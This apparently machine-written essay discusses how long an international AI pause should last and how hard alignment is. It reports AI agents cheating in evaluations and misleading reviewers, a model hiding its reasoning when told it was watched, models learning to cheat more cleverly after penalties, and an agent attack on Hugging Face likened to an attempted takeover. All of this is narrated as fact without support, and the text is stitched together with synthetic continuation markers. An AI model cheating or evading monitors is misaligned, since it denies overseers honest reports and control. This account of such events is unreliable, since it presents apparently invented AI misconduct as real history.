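About 2.4% of the agents' attempts involved cheating. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight cases it tried to mislead the reviewer. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that its monitor caught most of the cheating, since Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, but warns that future models might not.

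There are signs of this already. Rodriguez reports that GPT-6 Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning when researchers told it that someone was reading it. She says the testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI has said more generally that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Its president, Greg Brockman, expects that reading models' reasoning may become less effective as they do more computation without writing it out, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

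If AI agents stop writing down their plans, a fall in detected cheating could mean that they have become more honest or that they hide their cheating better, and people would need another way to tell which. This possibility weakens the case for handing alignment research over to AI.

In an essay of 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked developers to agree on which monitoring improvements they need before crossing each capability threshold, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). A pause would then end in steps, each with its own condition. Perplexity, the measure he proposes, is a poor guide to when those steps should come. As thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because nearly all of OpenAI's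 progress in that time came from work done after pretraining.

### A list of known measures

Buck Shlegeris told 80,000 Hours that he thinks roughly 40 known precautions would remove much of the problem. He was talking about AI that can replace AI researchers, so his list may not be enough for far more capable systems.

The best argument for this view is that developers can learn from many failures. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left an AI safety job in December 2025 because he thought current methods were good enough, says that models pick up human values from the text they train on. He adds that progress has been too smooth for one new model to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. In January David Dalrymple, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no more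 progress. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports both views but argues against them. In September Evan Hubinger, who is responsible for making Anthropic's systems safe, still put the chance at more than one in ten within a decade, according to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*.

The attack on Hugging Face partly fits the optimists' account, since people survived the failure and OpenAI then took frontier training off the internet. But Paul Christiano argues in his November lectures that the attack developed much as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not see people as obstacles or try to take full control (reproduced in Christiano, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He also says that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and developers can't learn from failures they don't see.

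If Shlegeris is right, the main purpose of an international agreement would be to make every developer take the precautions. He has become much more doubtful that companies have the time or the will to take them. Governments could agree on which precautions to require and let a developer resume training once inspectors confirm that it has complied. The pause might last months, but the rules would stay in force afterwards.

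### Decades of halted development

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI deny that people can learn this by trial and error. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers adjust billions of numbers until a model's behaviour scores well, without choosing its goals. A weak system could therefore behave well for many different reasons. Those reasons would start to matter once the system could overpower people, and after that nobody could correct a mistake. Chen and colleagues' success with models 4.7 times larger would not reassure Yudkowsky and Soares, because none of those models could overpower anyone.

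On this view, an agreement has to hold the whole world below the dangerous level while scientists develop a much better theory of how AI systems work. Governments could not set an end date for the agreement, but they could ask for evidence, such as the theory correctly predicting how existing models behave in untested situations. Even then, the first more capable system after the halt would be a gamble, because researchers could experiment only on existing systems. A halt of several decades would also require a strict ban on much AI research.

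The difficulty of alignment also affects what people should do if no agreement comes. The blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause but opposes telling careful companies to stop on their own, because he expects this to make things worse if the others keep racing. thezvi replies in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that people need a very good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone. Alexander's reason is weaker the harder alignment is, because a careful company is then less likely to get it right during a race.

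Christiano proposes a pause that could end much sooner. He thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be about 50% if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could, and that nobody can yet rely on any available fix. But he would probably slow down now only until governments and companies have the security, governance and risk management they need to stop later, when it matters most. Officials could check many of these preparations, such as chip registration and companies' ability to protect their models from theft. The preparations could be finished without solving alignment, though officials might then have to call a second, longer halt.

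### A permanent ban

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that people will never be able to control superintelligence. One of his arguments starts from a result in computer science that no method can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will ever do a particular thing. He also argues that people cannot fully predict a system smarter than they are, because if they could, they would be as smart as it is.

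The mathematical result rules out only a method that works for every program. Developers need to show that just one program is safe, and engineers do prove things about particular programs. But nobody designs large AI models in a way that makes such proofs practical.

His argument about time is stronger. A system that runs forever must never make a fatal mistake. Suppose a billion agents each make one important decision a day, and each decision independently has a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe within a year is then about 31%. People could reduce it by making sure no single decision can do so much damage, but that means keeping power away from the agents, which limits how people use AI.

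Yampolskiy also sees a conflict in the idea of control. A self-driving car that obeys an order to stop at once may stop in the middle of a motorway, while one that waits for a safe place has put its judgement ahead of its passenger's. The more capable the system, the more often its judgement will be better than its owners' and the less they will decide. OpenAI's leaders accept a version of this, saying that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control. In *AI #197*, thezvi concludes that without a good plan for an aligned superintelligence, it would be "kind of insane" to keep trying to build one.

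If Yampolskiy is right, an agreement would be a permanent ban that research could not end. It would be the kind of agreement closest to nuclear disarmament, in that it would achieve its purpose as soon as everyone stopped. But it would have to outlast every improvement in chips and algorithms, and people would give up the benefits of superintelligence for good, needlessly if he is wrong.

### Who could end a pause

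Governments would have to write an agreement before they knew which of these people was right, so the default outcome when they disagree about the evidence would matter a lot. If a pause has a fixed end date, training resumes unless both sides agree to extend it, whereas a pause that lasts until both accept a safety case continues as long as either objects. MIRI's draft agreement works the second way, because the agreement's two leading members must both approve every change to the limits.

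A pause that ends on a fixed date is safer for a country that fears a permanent disadvantage, and easier to agree to. But the side that expects to win the race could simply wait for it to end. Requiring both governments to consent before work resumes protects everyone from a premature restart, though it also lets a government that is behind reject a sound safety case in order to catch up. Outside experts could judge the case instead, but only if the two governments had agreed beforehand what would count as proof of safety, and researchers cannot yet tell them what would.
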